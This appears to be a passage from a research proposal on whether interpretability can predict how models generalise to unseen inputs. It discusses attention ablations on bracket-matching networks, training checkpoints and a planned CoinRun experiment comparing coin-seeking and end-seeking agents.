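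Disabling parts of the networks on familiar strings is a poor way to test the predictions, because a part that seems unnecessary on those strings may be decisive on others. When *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* made all the attention uniform, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but behaviour on unfamiliar strings often changed substantially. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24.

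Repeating the classification on versions of each model saved throughout training could connect the results to path dependence by showing how early the classification predicts the final rule. Some one-layer models without weight decay seemed at first to judge unfamiliar strings by the first bracket but ended up counting, so an early prediction would have been wrong for them. *Same Features, Different Encodings*, a 2025 conference talk, takes a related approach by comparing networks that grok with networks that learn steadily, on modular addition and two other tasks.

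A positive result would still only be about rules, so the next step would be to repeat the experiment with agents. CoinRun is a natural choice, though Langosco and colleagues reported that seeds behaved consistently when the coin was always at the end. Placing the coin elsewhere in some training levels, but fewer than the 2% that largely fixed the problem, might produce a mixture of agents that seek the coin and agents that seek the end. One team would classify several hundred agents using levels with the coin in its usual place. The other would then move the coin, block the usual route and change the scenery, since an agent that seeks the coin should keep finding new ways to reach it.
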